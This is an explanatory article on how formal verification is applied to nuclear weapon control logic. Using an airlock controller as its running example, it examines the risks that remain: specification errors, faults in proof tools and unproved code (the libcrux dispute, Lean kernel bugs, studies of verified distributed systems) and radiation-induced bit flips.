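# Specification errors and hardware faults as the remaining risk in formally verified weapon logic

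## What a proof about weapon logic establishes

Formal verification uses mathematical proof, usually checked by machine, to show that a design meets its specification in every case that a model of the design covers. The specification states precisely in writing what the system must and must not do. Sandia National Laboratories, which designs the non-nuclear parts of American nuclear weapons, applies the method to the digital logic that controls them, because testing alone cannot confirm that the logic is as safe as US rules require.

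Even a flawless proof leaves two possible sources of failure. The specification may not express what people need, and the hardware may stop behaving as the model assumes, especially when exposed to radiation, a fire or a crash. Neural networks, which underlie most of today's AI, have corresponding weaknesses, and a few altered bits in their memory can change what they do. Comparing the two kinds of system means asking where each one's residual risk lies, which is the chance of harm that remains after engineers have accounted for every proof and protection.

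### The always/never requirement

Under the rule in *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Department of Defense's handbook on nuclear weapons, a US nuclear weapon must always detonate on its target when the President has authorized it and must never detonate otherwise. Engineers call this "always/never". The two requirements conflict because every device that blocks an accidental detonation can also fail and turn the weapon into a dud. *One in a Million, Given the Accident*, by the Sandia engineer Weaver, recounts that when Sandia pushed for extra sensing switches on missile warheads in the late 1950s, the Army objected that they would hurt reliability.

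Nobody can literally guarantee "never", so the government works with probabilities, but for some years these were not clearly defined. Some agencies assumed that an accident had already happened, while others included the chance of the accident. A figure might cover one weapon or the whole stockpile, over a year or a lifetime. In 1968 Carl Walske, the Pentagon official responsible for atomic energy, settled the matter by setting two limits. Both remain almost unchanged in the Department of Energy order now in force, *Nuclear Explosive and Weapon Surety Program* (2026).

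In normal environments, each weapon must have no more than a one-in-a-billion chance of detonating prematurely over its lifetime. If 5,000 weapons each just met this limit, the chance that at least one would detonate prematurely would be about one in 200,000.

In abnormal environments, the limit is one in a million per credible accident or exposure. This probability is conditional on the accident or exposure having occurred. Keeping bombers on the ground makes crashes rarer and the country safer, but it does not help a weapon meet this limit.

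Both limits apply only until the weapon receives its enabling inputs, the signals and conditions that operate its safety devices. Both also concern nuclear detonation in a narrow sense, a nuclear energy release equal to four pounds of TNT or more. At Palomares in Spain in 1966, the conventional explosive in two bombs went off after a mid-air collision and scattered radioactive material. Under this definition, no nuclear detonation took place. (A further one-in-a-million limit covers the case where the high explosive ignites at a single point, but that is a matter of weapon physics and not of control logic.)

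A normal environment, in the technical sense, is one that the weapon must survive without losing reliability. This includes routine handling in storage and transport and the stresses of a missile launch. In an abnormal environment, the weapon must stay safe but need not work. The Department of Defense gives aircraft and vehicle accidents, lightning, shipboard fires and bullet strikes as examples.

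### Why testing cannot reach these figures

If a device fails each test with probability *p*, the chance that it passes *n* independent tests in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To conclude with 95% confidence that *p* is below one in a million, engineers would need about three million tests without a failure. For one in a billion, they would need three billion simulated weapon lifetimes. Another Sandia engineer, Wolfgang (2012), estimates in *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* that verifying the one-in-a-million level would take tens or hundreds of thousands of parts. That is fewer than the simple calculation suggests, but still far more than the weapons program would ever build.

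The accident record helps even less. Wolfgang counts 32 US nuclear weapon accidents, none with a nuclear detonation. Even if all 32 had been alike, the same arithmetic would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a detonation probability above about 9% per accident. But they varied, and in several of the early ones the nuclear material was not inside the weapon. According to Weaver, Sandia's safety engineers judged in the late 1960s that the accidents were too few and the range of possible accidents too wide for any meaningful calculation.

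Designers of physical safety devices found a partial workaround. They build two subsystems, show that each fails less than once in a thousand times, and multiply the two probabilities. About three thousand tests without a failure can support a claim of one in a thousand, so collecting the evidence is feasible. But the multiplication is valid only if the subsystems fail independently. A common-cause failure, in which one cause defeats both, makes the product meaningless, and Weaver notes that independence is harder to ensure in more complex designs.

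Engineers testing how heat flows through a casing can infer a good deal about its behavior at 410 degrees from results at 400 and 420. They can't do this with digital logic, because a controller that behaves correctly for a million inputs may do something entirely different on the next, so they would have to test every input. Epifanovskaya (2022), in *When Software Bugs Go Nuclear*, borrows an example of a program with just four 32-bit variables. Testing all 2¹²⁸ combinations of their values at a thousand per second would take about 10²⁸ years. Duplication doesn't protect against design flaws either, because every copy of the software has the same ones.

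Older weapons avoided much of this by using analog signals and mechanical switches. Epifanovskaya, who worked as a systems engineer in the weapons complex, gives two reasons why newer weapons use software. Modern aircraft communicate through digital interfaces, so the weapons they carry must too, and engineers can fix a software fault by changing a few lines, while fixing a custom chip might take months. She concludes that weapon software cannot meet Walske's limits unless its designers make it suitable for mathematical analysis from the beginning.

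Sandia had reached much the same position. Morris Wright, Armstrong and colleagues (2023), in *Formal Methods*, accept testing and simulation for things like aerodynamics and heat transfer, but argue that always/never requirements on digital parts call for mathematical reasoning. This is more tractable than it sounds because the controllers are simple. *Dishwashers of Armageddon* (Armstrong, Evans and colleagues, 2019) compares them to the controller in a dishwasher, except that a weapon controller must satisfy a long list of strict requirements. Formal methods often fail on large programs, so small logic with many strict requirements is close to the ideal case.

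### An airlock door as a stand-in

Most details of a weapon controller are secret, so a public example with the same logical structure is better for teaching. *Command Interleaving for Environment Induced Fault Mitigation in High Consequence Embedded Software* (Williams, 2026), also from Sandia, discusses operations that a device must be able to perform, but at most once and only with human authorization. One of its examples is the outer door of a space station's airlock, which should open only if the inner door is closed and the pressure in the airlock matches the pressure outside. If an attempt fails, the system should not retry by itself, because the apparent failure may only be a lost confirmation signal. It is better for the door not to open at all than to open early or twice.

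A specification for the door controller could have four clauses:

1. The controller issues the open command only when it holds an authorization from the crew.
2. Each authorization allows at most one open command. If the attempt fails, another attempt needs a fresh authorization.
3. The controller issues the open command only when the inner door is closed and the two pressures are equal.
4. When the controller holds an authorization and the conditions in clause 3 are met, it issues the open command.

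Clauses 1 to 3 state what the controller must never do, and clause 4 states what it must always do. Without clause 4, a controller that kept the door shut forever would satisfy the specification.

The design itself is a state machine, a list of the conditions a device can be in and the events that move it from one to another. This one starts in Locked and has six possible moves:

- Locked → Authorized: the crew gives an authorization, which the controller stores.
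- Authorized → Opening: the inner door is closed and the pressures are equal. In a single step, the controller issues the open command and erases the authorization.
- Authorized → Locked: the crew cancels or a time limit runs out, and the controller erases the authorization.
- Opening → Open: a sensor shows that the outer door has opened.
- Opening → Locked: the attempt fails.
- Open → Locked: the crew closes the outer door.

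### Model checking and theorem proving

A model checker is a program that takes a state machine and a clause in logical notation and works out whether any possible sequence of events breaks the clause. The airlock has four states and three yes-or-no conditions (whether the inner door is open, whether the pressures match, and whether the controller holds an authorization), which makes at most 32 combinations. The checker covers every combination the machine can reach. If a sequence of events breaks the clause, the checker outputs that sequence step by step as a counterexample.

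In *Q*, Pollard, Armstrong and colleagues (2022) describe a set of tools that Sandia uses on high-consequence controllers. They demonstrate the tools on a toy example, a coffee maker that waits for a coin, asks for confirmation and then brews for two clock ticks. One safety clause requires that the machine never be back in its confirmation state when the coffee has finished brewing. In the checker's notation this is `AG !(state = confirm & brew = 2)`, where `AG` means "on all paths, in every state" and `!` means "not". When the checker finds a counterexample, the tools turn it into a test case that the designers can run to investigate the fault, which can be in either the design or the clause.

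Model checking is more feasible than testing 2¹²⁸ combinations, partly because the model leaves things out. The airlock model, for example, has no pressure readings, only "equal" and "not equal". Model checkers can also handle huge sets of states at once by storing a compact formula that describes each set instead of listing its members. Still, ten components with ten states each have ten billion joint states, and Pollard and colleagues report that models with more than two or three parts running in parallel can already cause problems, with files that sometimes run to many gigabytes.

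Theorem proving instead derives the clause from the definition of the design by rules of logic, and a computer checks each step. Clause 2 is a good example because the airlock may open any number of times over its life. Let *a* be the number of authorizations the crew has given, *c* the number of open commands issued, and *h* the number of authorizations the controller now holds, either 0 or 1. The claim is that *c* + *h* ≤ *a* at all times. It holds at the start, when all three are zero. A new authorization raises *a* and *h* by one each. An open command raises *c* by one and lowers *h* by one, so the sum stays the same. A cancellation lowers *h*, and the other moves change nothing. Every move preserves the inequality, so it holds after any number of moves, and there can never be more open commands than authorizations.

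Controllers run code, not diagrams, so Sandia needs a chain of such proofs. An analyst first translates the system's requirements by hand from a Word document into a state machine. The team then proves that each component's more detailed specification refines the system specification, meaning that the component can do nothing the system specification forbids. Further proofs connect the component specification to the source code, and a compiler that has itself been proved correct translates the source code into machine instructions. A "never" clause proved for the system specification then also holds at every lower level.

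The method is in use on real programs. Mahmood (2023) describes proofs of refinement between system and component specifications on systems that Sandia is developing. Armstrong (2023) reports in *Formal Methods in PSAAP IV* that the approach has already prevented defects, but does not name any. Testing continues alongside the proofs. According to Sandia News, a test platform that can run with real hardware in the loop has produced qualification evidence for the W80-4 warhead's controller.

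### The conditional form of the result

Every proof of this kind has the form "if … then". Write H for the assumption that the hardware behaves as the model describes, E for the assumptions about the environment, and T for the assumption that the trusted base is correct. The trusted base is everything that must work for the proof to hold of the running system but that the proof does not itself cover: the proof tools, any unproved part of the compiler, the runtime and other unproved code. Let S be the specification and R the real requirement, the thing people need whether or not anyone has written it down. Then:

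If H, E and T hold, the running system meets S. If the system meets S, and S captures R, it is safe.

The proof establishes only the first line. The second depends on validation, which means checking that the specification expresses what people need. Any one of the premises can fail even if the others hold.

| Premise | What it assumes | How it could fail in the airlock |
|---|---|---|
| H, hardware | Processor and memory carry out the logic as modeled | A charged particle flips the bit that records an authorization |
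| E, environment | Inputs from outside behave as the model assumes | Both pressure sensors lose power and read zero, so the readings match |
| T, trusted base | Tools and unproved code are correct | A faulty library routine overwrites the controller's stored state |
| S captures R | The clauses express the real need | The inner door opens while the outer door is still moving |

The proof of clause 2 shows that every move in the diagram preserves *c* + *h* ≤ *a*. The hardware failure, a flipped bit that changes *h* from 0 to 1, is not one of those moves, so the proof does not cover it, even though the proof contains no error. Armstrong and colleagues treat malfunctions as extra behavior beyond what the designers intended, so some of them can be added to the model and reasoned about in proofs as well.

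In the last row, everything works as specified, but the specification has a gap. Clause 3 covers the moment when the controller issues the open command, and none of the four clauses covers the seconds that follow. The inner door could therefore open while the outer door is still swinging, and the controller would still have met its specification. The gap is easy to fix once someone notices it, either with a fifth clause or with a mechanical interlock that the model can then assume. As Epifanovskaya suggests, model checkers can help to make sure the specification itself is correct, but only up to a point. If an engineer had used the checker to test whether both doors could ever be open together, it would have found the fatal sequence at once. A checker can also find clauses that contradict each other or a state with no way out, but it cannot check a requirement that nobody thought of.

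The conditional form also explains why a proof does not deliver a figure like one in a billion. Let *q* with a subscript stand for the chance that a premise is false, over one weapon lifetime or one accident as the limit requires. Since harm requires at least one false premise,

> P(harm) ≤ *q*_H + *q*_E + *q*_T + *q*_R.

To claim one in a billion from the proof alone, engineers would have to show that these four terms sum to less than that. Physicists can measure some of the rates that go into *q*_H. Nobody can measure *q*_R, the chance that the specification omits something that matters, so any number for it would be a judgment. The inequality gives only an upper bound, because a false premise removes the guarantee without necessarily causing harm.

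In an abnormal environment, *q*_H may be close to one. A circuit board in a fuel fire will stop behaving like its model, and the one-in-a-million limit applies after the fire has started. US designers therefore rely mainly on passive physical features, not working logic, for safety in accidents. *Formal Verification of High-Consequence Controls*, a 2016 poster by Armstrong, Hulette and colleagues on Sandia's verification team, says that the need to fail safely in accidents exceeds what the usual formal tools provide.

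### Neural networks and their weights

A neural network is a program whose behavior comes mostly from stored numbers, called weights, rather than from rules a programmer wrote. It is made of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies the numbers *x*₁ … *x*ₙ from the previous layer by weights *w*₁ … *w*ₙ, adds the results and a further weight *b*, and applies a fixed function *f*, so its output is *f*(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*). A large network has many billions of weights. Training sets them by repeatedly running the network on examples, measuring the error, and shifting each weight slightly in the direction that reduces it. If the airlock had a camera and a network that judged whether the person inside was wearing a sealed suit, engineers could write down every multiplication the network performs, but not the clause it ought to satisfy, because nobody knows how to define "wearing a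 sealed suit" as a condition on pixel brightness. The weights would also sit in memory as bits that can flip, like the controller's record of an authorization.

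## Wrong specifications, missing requirements and code outside the proof

Even when the hardware works, a wrong specification, a false assumption about the environment or a fault in the trusted base can undermine a safety proof. Sandia has not named the defects that its proofs caught, so the public evidence comes mainly from cryptography, data compression and distributed databases. The airlock controller example shows how each kind of error could arise, which makes those cases easier to follow.

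### Five errors in the airlock controller

Clause 3 allows the open command only when "the two pressures are equal", but an airlock involves three pressures: in the cabin, in the lock and outside. Suppose an engineer formalizes the clause as a comparison of the cabin and lock pressures, and designs the controller on the same misreading. The controller will open the outer door onto a vacuum while the lock is full of air. The proof succeeds because the formal clause and the design contain the same error. If a colleague had designed the controller and read the clause correctly, the proof would have failed and exposed the mistake.

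A missing clause is harder to notice. The design lets the crew cancel an authorization, but none of the four clauses requires this. An engineer could remove cancellation from the controller and all four proofs would still succeed, because they cover only those clauses.

A clause can also hold vacuously, meaning that it holds because its "if" part is never true. Clause 4 says that if the controller holds an authorization and the conditions in clause 3 are met, it issues the open command. In logic, such a statement is true whenever its "if" part is false. Suppose an error in the model lets the pressures become equal only while the inner door is open. The "if" part of clause 4 is then never true, so the clause holds whatever the controller does. Clauses 1 to 3 hold too, because the controller in this model never issues a command. The proof therefore covers none of the times the real door opens.

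The model also assumes that each authorization message represents one decision by the crew. If the communication link delivers a message twice, and the copy arrives after the crew has closed the door again, the controller will store it as a new authorization and may open the door a second time, even though the crew made only one decision. The inequality *c* + *h* ≤ *a* still holds because *a* counts messages received, and the proof does not represent the crew's decisions.

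The fifth error lies in the trusted base. In the model, the controller issues the open command and erases the authorization in a single step, but a processor needs at least two instructions. If another routine interrupts between them and finds the authorization still in memory, it could issue a second command. The model has no state between the two actions, so a proof about the model cannot rule this out. Sandia's refinement proofs and proved compiler are meant to close this gap. Where such a link is missing, the unproved code becomes part of the trusted base.

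### The dispute over verified cryptography

The largest recent collection of real cases is *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026), which presents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in libcrux, a cryptographic library, and its companion library, hpke-rs. Cryspen, the company that develops libcrux, has formally verified many of libcrux's core modules. The firm behind the study, Symbolic Software, has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells code audits and later released a competitor to hpke-rs, but anyone can check most of the errors it reports against the published code and standards.

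Nine of the thirteen were in unproved code, so the premise that failed was T, the trusted base. One came to light in late 2025, when the libcrux library silently produced wrong outputs on certain platforms, causing decryption failures in the messaging app Signal (Symbolic Software, 2026). Another involved numbers that an encryption program may use only once, like the airlock's authorizations. The counter that supplied them could pass its maximum and return to zero, after which the library would reuse the numbers.

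A third case is a vacuous check in running code. ML-DSA, a US standard for digital signatures meant to resist quantum computers, requires the verifier to reject any signature containing a number at or above a certain limit. According to Symbolic Software's *Even More Bugs in Cryspen's libcrux* (2026), a programmer had doubled one constant in that check, so with the smallest set of parameters the code used a limit of 262,066 instead of 130,994. The signature format cannot hold a number above 131,072, so the check could never reject anything. Libcrux would accept some malformed signatures that other programs rejected. Cryspen merged a fix in March 2026.

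In Cryspen's first public reply, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, co-founder Bhargavan (2026) acknowledged bugs in unverified parts of libcrux but wrote that "no bugs have been found in the verified code". One of the bugs was Bhargavan's own, in a fallback routine that never ran on the newer machines used for testing. Bhargavan also listed what users must trust besides the proofs, including the compiler, the system libraries and the verification tools.

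The reply gives longer-term evidence from HACL*, an older verified library that Firefox and Linux use. Its developers wrote about 245,000 lines of verified source, from which their tools generate about 135,000 lines of C and assembly code. In nine years they twice found errors in the specifications and had to change both code and proofs. Users more often found bugs in the unproved connecting code, although the compiler adds only about 1,800 lines of it. Specification errors therefore look uncommon in a mature project, but they occurred here even though the field has published mathematical standards to copy from.

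Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, responded with *We Found Bugs in Cryspen's Verified Code*, which reported two errors in the specification of ML-KEM, a standard for exchanging encryption keys, and one in a proof. The simplest is a rounding error. Integer division discards the remainder, so to round to the nearest whole number, a program first adds half the divisor to the number being divided. Compression in ML-KEM divides by 3,329, so it adds 1,664. Decompression divides by 2ᵈ, where *d* is the number of bits kept, so it should add 2ᵈ⁻¹, but the specification added 1,664 there as well. With *d* = 1, it decompressed zero to 832 instead of zero.

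(The post puts the disagreement with the standard at every input for all five values of *d* in use. That is too strong. At *d* = 11 the two formulas agree on about two inputs in three, including zero.)

The other specification error left out a mathematical transformation, so encryption added two quantities in different representations, like adding a sound's frequencies to its waveform. The error in the proof was a lemma stating that certain 12-bit values, which can be as high as 4,095, always fit in a single bit. A week later Symbolic Software added a fourth case, in Cryspen's proofs for ML-DSA. These relied on a description of the processor's multiplication instructions that multiplied *x* by *x* instead of *x* by *y*. A setting hid the definition from the prover, which used unproved axioms about it instead.

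None of the four seems to have produced a wrong result for a user. Cryspen's running code rounded correctly, applied the transformation and used real multiplication instructions. Symbolic Software reports no fault in the code that the false lemma describes. Bhargavan's sentence about verified code is defensible if "code" means the program that runs. But Cryspen's documentation listed the module with the false lemma as fully verified, even though its build settings made the prover accept the lemma without checking it.

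For the rounding constant and the missing transformation, the ML-KEM code and its specification compute different values, so a working prover could not have shown that they agree. The proof would have failed, and somebody would have looked for the reason. Both errors survived from August 2024 because the build also skipped the proof that connects the code to the specification. Symbolic Software argues that even complete proofs would only have shown the code correct against the wrong mathematics, but this can't be right for these two errors.

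In general, code can be proved correct against a wrong specification only if the code shares the specification's error, the specification is too loose to rule out incorrect code, or a fault in the axioms or tools hides the conflict between the two. In the cases of the rounding constant and the missing transformation, S did not capture R, and unchecked proofs made the problem worse. The false lemma and the multiplication error belong under T because the prover accepted the statements involved without proof.

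Kobeissi also examined Amazon's verified cryptographic library and found the same types of failure. The two projects differed considerably in how they documented the limits of their proofs and whether they reran the proofs automatically. Cryspen later filed security advisories of its own. The flyingpenguin blog post *RustSec Integrity Breach Hides Dangerous Crypto Flaw*, which takes Kobeissi's side, quotes Bhargavan as conceding that "we did not do great with these advisories."

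### Faults in the tools behind the proof

Lean is both a programming language and a proof assistant, a program that checks the proofs people write in it. Ten AI agents used it to write lean-zip, a version of the widely used compression library zlib, and to prove theorems about the code. One of the main theorems is that compressing any data smaller than a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original.

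This theorem alone does not guarantee compression, because it would also hold for two programs that only copied their input, just as the airlock's "never" clauses hold for a door that stays shut. It also does not cover files that didn't come from a genuine compressor, which are the ones an attacker would send.

*Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, on kirancodes.me, describes an April 2026 experiment in which the author removed the theorems and documentation from a verified program and had the AI model Claude look for faults. Claude ran sixteen fuzzers, programs that feed software huge numbers of altered inputs, for about nineteen hours. In 105,823,818 runs, they found no memory errors in the proved code.

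They found two faults outside the proof. The part of lean-zip that reads archive files used the size given in the file's header without checking it, so a 156-byte file with a stated size of several exabytes made the program run out of memory and crash. No theorem covered this part, and nobody had written down the requirement that the stated size be plausible. The other fault was in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program needs. When a program requested an extremely large block of memory, a calculation could overflow and the runtime would reserve only a few bytes. The missing requirement means that S did not capture R, and the overflow is a failure of T.

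The 105 million runs are weaker evidence for the theorems than they appear, because the tools were looking mainly for crashes and memory errors, and Lean's language rules prevent most memory errors whether or not anyone proves a theorem about the program. The experiment supports the whole approach of writing programs in Lean, but it does not show how much the proofs contributed and how much the language did.

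All of this depends on Lean's kernel, the comparatively small program that checks each proof step. If the kernel accepts a false step, the proofs that rely on it can't be trusted. On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published what appeared to be a disproof of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a simple rule for generating numbers. The kernel accepted it and reported no unproved axioms. Brossard (2026), in *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug*, an advisory to security specialists, demonstrated the same weakness with a "proof" that 0 = 1. Brossard pointed out that anyone who had used Lean to produce evidence for a safety or security certificate would need to recheck those proofs on a repaired kernel.

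The false disproof also passed nanoda, a separately written checker, and Brossard concluded that independent rechecking had not been enough. According to the release note from Lean (2026), nanoda did not share the kernel's bug, and Kumar had exploited an unrelated bug in nanoda at the same time. Fooling both checkers therefore required finding two different bugs. The note dates the repaired version to July 28, but Brossard wrote five days later that no stable release contained the fix.

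Other kernel bugs were found in the same weeks. A week before that repair, Lean (2026) had fixed one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of the AI model GPT-5.6 Sol, and the August release notes from Lean (2026) list several more. Official kernels up to version 4.33.0 accepted a later false proof, preserved in Lean's *Test "proj-of-stuck-prop"*, but other kernels rejected it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, said "This is going to keep happening" about the Collatz case.

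These false proofs depend on carefully constructed input, so nobody is likely to write one by accident. For an honest team, kernel bugs probably add little to *q*_T, the chance of a fault in the trusted base. But a weapon program also has to consider sabotage, where kernel bugs matter more because a supplier could deliver a forged proof with a faulty component. Checking every proof with several independent kernels makes forgery harder but doesn't rule it out.

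The compiler can also be at fault. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes a Lean function that extracts part of a text. For a position far beyond the end of the text, the function's logical definition gave an empty result, while the compiled program returned the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and a contradiction can be used to prove anything, including Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. This works only in proofs that rely on compiled code, and Lean lists that reliance as an extra axiom, so a careful reader could have noticed it.

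Translation tools raise the same problem. To prove properties of libcrux, Cryspen uses hax, which converts the source code into the prover's language in 35 phases. A proof about the converted program applies to the original only if every phase preserves the program's meaning, and Kobeissi (2026) reports in *Verification Facade* that some do not.

### False assumptions about the world

This pattern predates the Cryspen dispute. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three research systems that keep copies of data consistent across several computers. They read the code and specifications, deliberately damaged network traffic and files, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found sixteen bugs, but none in the proved protocols, where they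 had searched for more than eight months.

Eleven of the sixteen bugs were in the unproved code that connects the protocol to the network and the disk. Many came from false assumptions about the environment, so premises E and T failed together. Verdi's server relied on one network read returning a whole request, and crashed when only part of it had arrived. Chapar relied on a reliable network but used one that can deliver a message twice. When a message arrived twice, the server applied an old update again and overwrote newer data. The airlock's duplicated authorization is the same kind of error.

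Duplicated messages also exposed a specification error in IronFleet. Its specification did not guarantee that the system would carry out each request exactly once, which is the same kind of guarantee as clause 2 of the airlock. Course notes from MIT's *Study of correctness of verified systems* use the omission as an example of a specification that guarantees too little.

Putting the three investigations side by side shows where the faults were:

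| Investigation | Specification or proof text | Proof tools or runtime | Unproved code | Proved code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fonseca and colleagues | 2 | 3 | 11 | 0 |
| Kobeissi | 4 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| kirancodes.me | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Of 31 faults, 21 were in unproved code and none was in proved code that runs. These are not failure rates, because the investigators chose their targets and searched in different ways. Still, people looking for faults in verified software have repeatedly had to look outside what the proofs cover. This is a reason to keep the unproved code in a weapon controller very small. The counts are weaker evidence about missing requirements, because investigators who compare a program with its specification are unlikely to notice something absent from both.

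A well-known military example of a false assumption comes from software that nobody had formally verified. Huffman (2019) recounts in *Safety Threats from Electronic Products*, a set of Sandia training slides, that in September 1983 a new Soviet warning system reported five missile launches from the United States. Sunlight had reflected off high clouds in a rare alignment, and the software interpreted it as launches. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged that the alarm was false because ground radar showed nothing and it seemed odd that the United States would attack with only five missiles.

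A later review of the Soviet system found other software defects, and formal verification might have caught some of those. It would not have dealt with the sunlight. Imagine a clause requiring the system to report a launch whenever the satellite detects a flash with certain features. The software could satisfy this clause perfectly and still raise the alarm, because the mistake was the belief that only rockets produce such flashes. Radar was a useful check because reflected sunlight does not affect it. (The false alarms at NORAD, the North American air defense command, in 1980 came from a failed chip.)

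Huffman's slides also cover the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its guidance software converted a value related to the rocket's horizontal motion into a 16-bit integer, which was too small to hold it. The main computer crashed, and the backup had already crashed because it was running the same software. The rocket failed 37 seconds into the flight. A proof could have helped if the specification had given the true range of values for the new rocket. If the specified range had been too narrow, the proof would have succeeded even though the value could overflow in flight.

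### How engineers check a specification

Requirements at first exist only in people's heads and in prose, such as Sandia's Word documents. Sewell and Pichon-Pharabod (2026) argue in *Escaping the Quicksand* that prose describes the behavior of real systems poorly because it is almost always ambiguous and incomplete, and nobody can run a test against it directly.

They recommend specifications that a computer can execute as a test oracle, checking whether the specification allows the recorded behavior of a system. For the airlock, engineers would log every command, door movement and pressure reading in a simulator or on a real door, then run a program that checks the log against the four clauses. If the log violates a clause, either the controller or the clause is wrong, and someone has to find out which. Just writing such a specification helps, because its author must decide what should happen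 in every case.

In the libcrux case, executing the decompression specification on an input of zero would have revealed the wrong constant. But this works only when somebody knows the right answer, and the requirements for a new controller don't come with known answers as cryptography standards do. Logs also contain only events that happened during testing, and no log can violate a clause that is missing from the specification. A person has to see the door open at the wrong moment and recognize that this is a problem even though the specification allows it.

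Vacuity checks take less work. For each clause of the form "if P, then Q", the engineer has the model checker look for a case where P is true. For clause 4, the query is `EF (authorized & inner_closed & equal)`, where `EF` means "on some path, eventually". If no such path exists, the clause is vacuous. The same idea applies to running code. A programmer who had tried to make the ML-DSA check reject a signature that decodes normally would have found this impossible. Passing a vacuity check shows only that the clause applies at least once. The clause may still miss most of the situations that matter, or require the wrong thing in all of them.

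Comparing two descriptions of the same system can catch many wrong clauses. Heitmeyer, Kirby and colleagues (1998), in *Using Abstraction and Model Checking to Detect Safety Violations in Requirements Specifications*, tried this at the US Naval Research Laboratory on a contractor's draft requirements for a weapons control panel, with a planned program of about 15,000 lines of code. The draft described how the panel should operate and listed six safety properties in prose.

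The team first rewrote the operating description as tables. A program that looks for missing cases, circular definitions and similar faults found numerous errors in the description. The team then turned the six safety properties into logical formulas and used a model checker to test whether the tables satisfied them. The tables contained real-valued quantities, which made the number of possible states infinite, so the team removed variables irrelevant to a property and replaced large ranges of values with a few representative ones, using methods they had shown to be mathematically sound. The checker found a sequence of events that broke one of the properties. The team replayed it in a simulator of the full specification and confirmed a real defect that could damage the weapon system. All this took slightly more than one person-week.

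The comparison works best when different people write the two descriptions. Heitmeyer and colleagues took both from one contractor's document, so a misunderstanding that ran through the document would have appeared in both descriptions and gone unnoticed. Even separate teams may start from the same prose. If two engineers read "the two pressures" as the cabin and the lock, their specifications will agree even though the airlock is still dangerous.

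Deliberate mutation tests the specification by damaging the design. An engineer introduces one fault at a time and runs the proofs again. If every clause still holds, the specification does not restrict that part of the design's behavior. Four mutations of the airlock controller give these results:

| Change to the design | Result |
|---|---|
| The controller ignores the position of the inner door | Clause 3 fails |
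| After a failed attempt, the controller repeats the open command by itself | Clauses 1 and 2 fail |
| The controller never issues the open command | Clause 4 fails |
| The controller ignores cancellations | All four clauses hold |

The last row shows that the clause about cancellation is missing. Mutation would also have been useful at Cryspen. The prover never checked the definition of multiplication, so an engineer could have replaced it with any other formula without breaking any proofs, which would have been a clear warning. If a build accepts a false statement without checking it, it would also accept any mutation of that statement.

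Mutation cannot reveal a requirement that is missing from both the specification and the design. The airlock design has no move that holds the inner door shut while the outer one is in motion, so there is nothing for a mutation to change. An engineer also has to examine each surviving mutation, because some are harmless.

### Whether model checkers make specifications correct

The weapons control panel case is good evidence for a modest version of Epifanovskaya's claim that model checkers help make specifications correct. The checker quickly found a dangerous error in a real military requirements document, at the stage when it was cheapest to correct. Heitmeyer and colleagues also cite earlier work on hardware in which model checking exposed errors in the stated properties as well as in the design.

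But the checker found the error because two parts of the document disagreed. It had no information about what the panel's operators needed. A checker also cannot detect a false assumption about the environment, because the assumption is part of the model it takes as given.

The model also has to include the part of the system where the error would occur. *Multi-Grained Specifications for Distributed System Model Checking and Verification* (2024) examines ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of computers. Its protocol treats one action as a single step, but the program splits that action into several operations that run at the same time to improve speed. A model of the protocol alone cannot show bugs that arise when these operations overlap. The researchers found similar gaps between model and code in the published specifications of several other databases and cloud systems. Antithesis,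 a company that sells software testing, makes a similar point about Raft, another protocol for keeping computers in agreement. Programs based on Raft's formal specification still contain bugs, partly because the specification covers only the core of the protocol.

The claim therefore holds for contradictions, for vacuous clauses if someone checks for them, and for wrong clauses that conflict with a correct design. A missing requirement is found only if someone recognizes the danger in a sequence of events that the checker or simulator produces. A logic expert may notice only that the sequence satisfies the specification, so the people who will operate and maintain the system need to review it too.

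## Radiation and single-event upsets

The airlock proof shows that the controller never issues more open commands than the crew has authorized. It assumes that a stored bit keeps its value until the program changes it. Natural radiation can violate this assumption, which is part of premise H, that the hardware behaves as modeled. In a single-event upset, one energetic particle changes a stored bit without damaging the hardware. A correct program may then act on a value that neither the crew nor the sensors supplied.

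### How a particle flips a bit

The fast memory inside most processors, called static memory or SRAM, holds each bit in a loop of two inverters, circuits whose output is the opposite of their input. Each inverter's output keeps the other one in place, so the loop has two stable positions, which stand for 0 and 1. A flip happens in four steps:

1. A charged particle crosses the chip in a few picoseconds and knocks electrons loose along its path.
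2. If the path runs close to a transistor that is switched off, the electric field there collects the loose charge, which produces a short pulse of current.
3. The pulse drags the voltage on one side of the loop away from its proper value, while another transistor tries to pull it back.
4. If the collected charge exceeds a threshold, the second inverter switches before the voltage recovers. It then drives the first inverter to the new value, and the loop holds the wrong bit as firmly as it held the right one.

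The next time the program writes to that bit, the cell works normally.

At flight altitude, most upsets come from neutrons, which cosmic rays produce when they strike the air. A neutron has no charge and can't free electrons directly, but it can hit a silicon nucleus and knock out charged fragments that free them. Ladkin (2025), in *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall?*, doubts this explanation because in an early experiment that put half a memory chip in a neutron beam, far more bits flipped in one direction than in the other. This asymmetry is weak evidence against neutrons, because the chip stored each bit as charge on a capacitor, and a particle can drain such a cell more easily than fill it.

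Upsets are one of several effects that radiation has on chips:

| Effect | What happens | How it ends |
|---|---|---|
| Single upset | One stored bit flips | The program overwrites the bit |
| Multiple-bit upset | One particle flips several bits, usually neighbors | The program overwrites all of them |
| Transient | A false pulse runs through the logic, and matters only if a memory element captures it | The pulse fades, but a captured error stays until something overwrites it |
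| Latch-up | The particle opens a path for a heavy current inside the chip | Someone or something cuts the power, if the chip has not burned out first |
| Cumulative damage | Many particles slowly degrade the transistors | Usually only a new chip helps |

### How often bits flip

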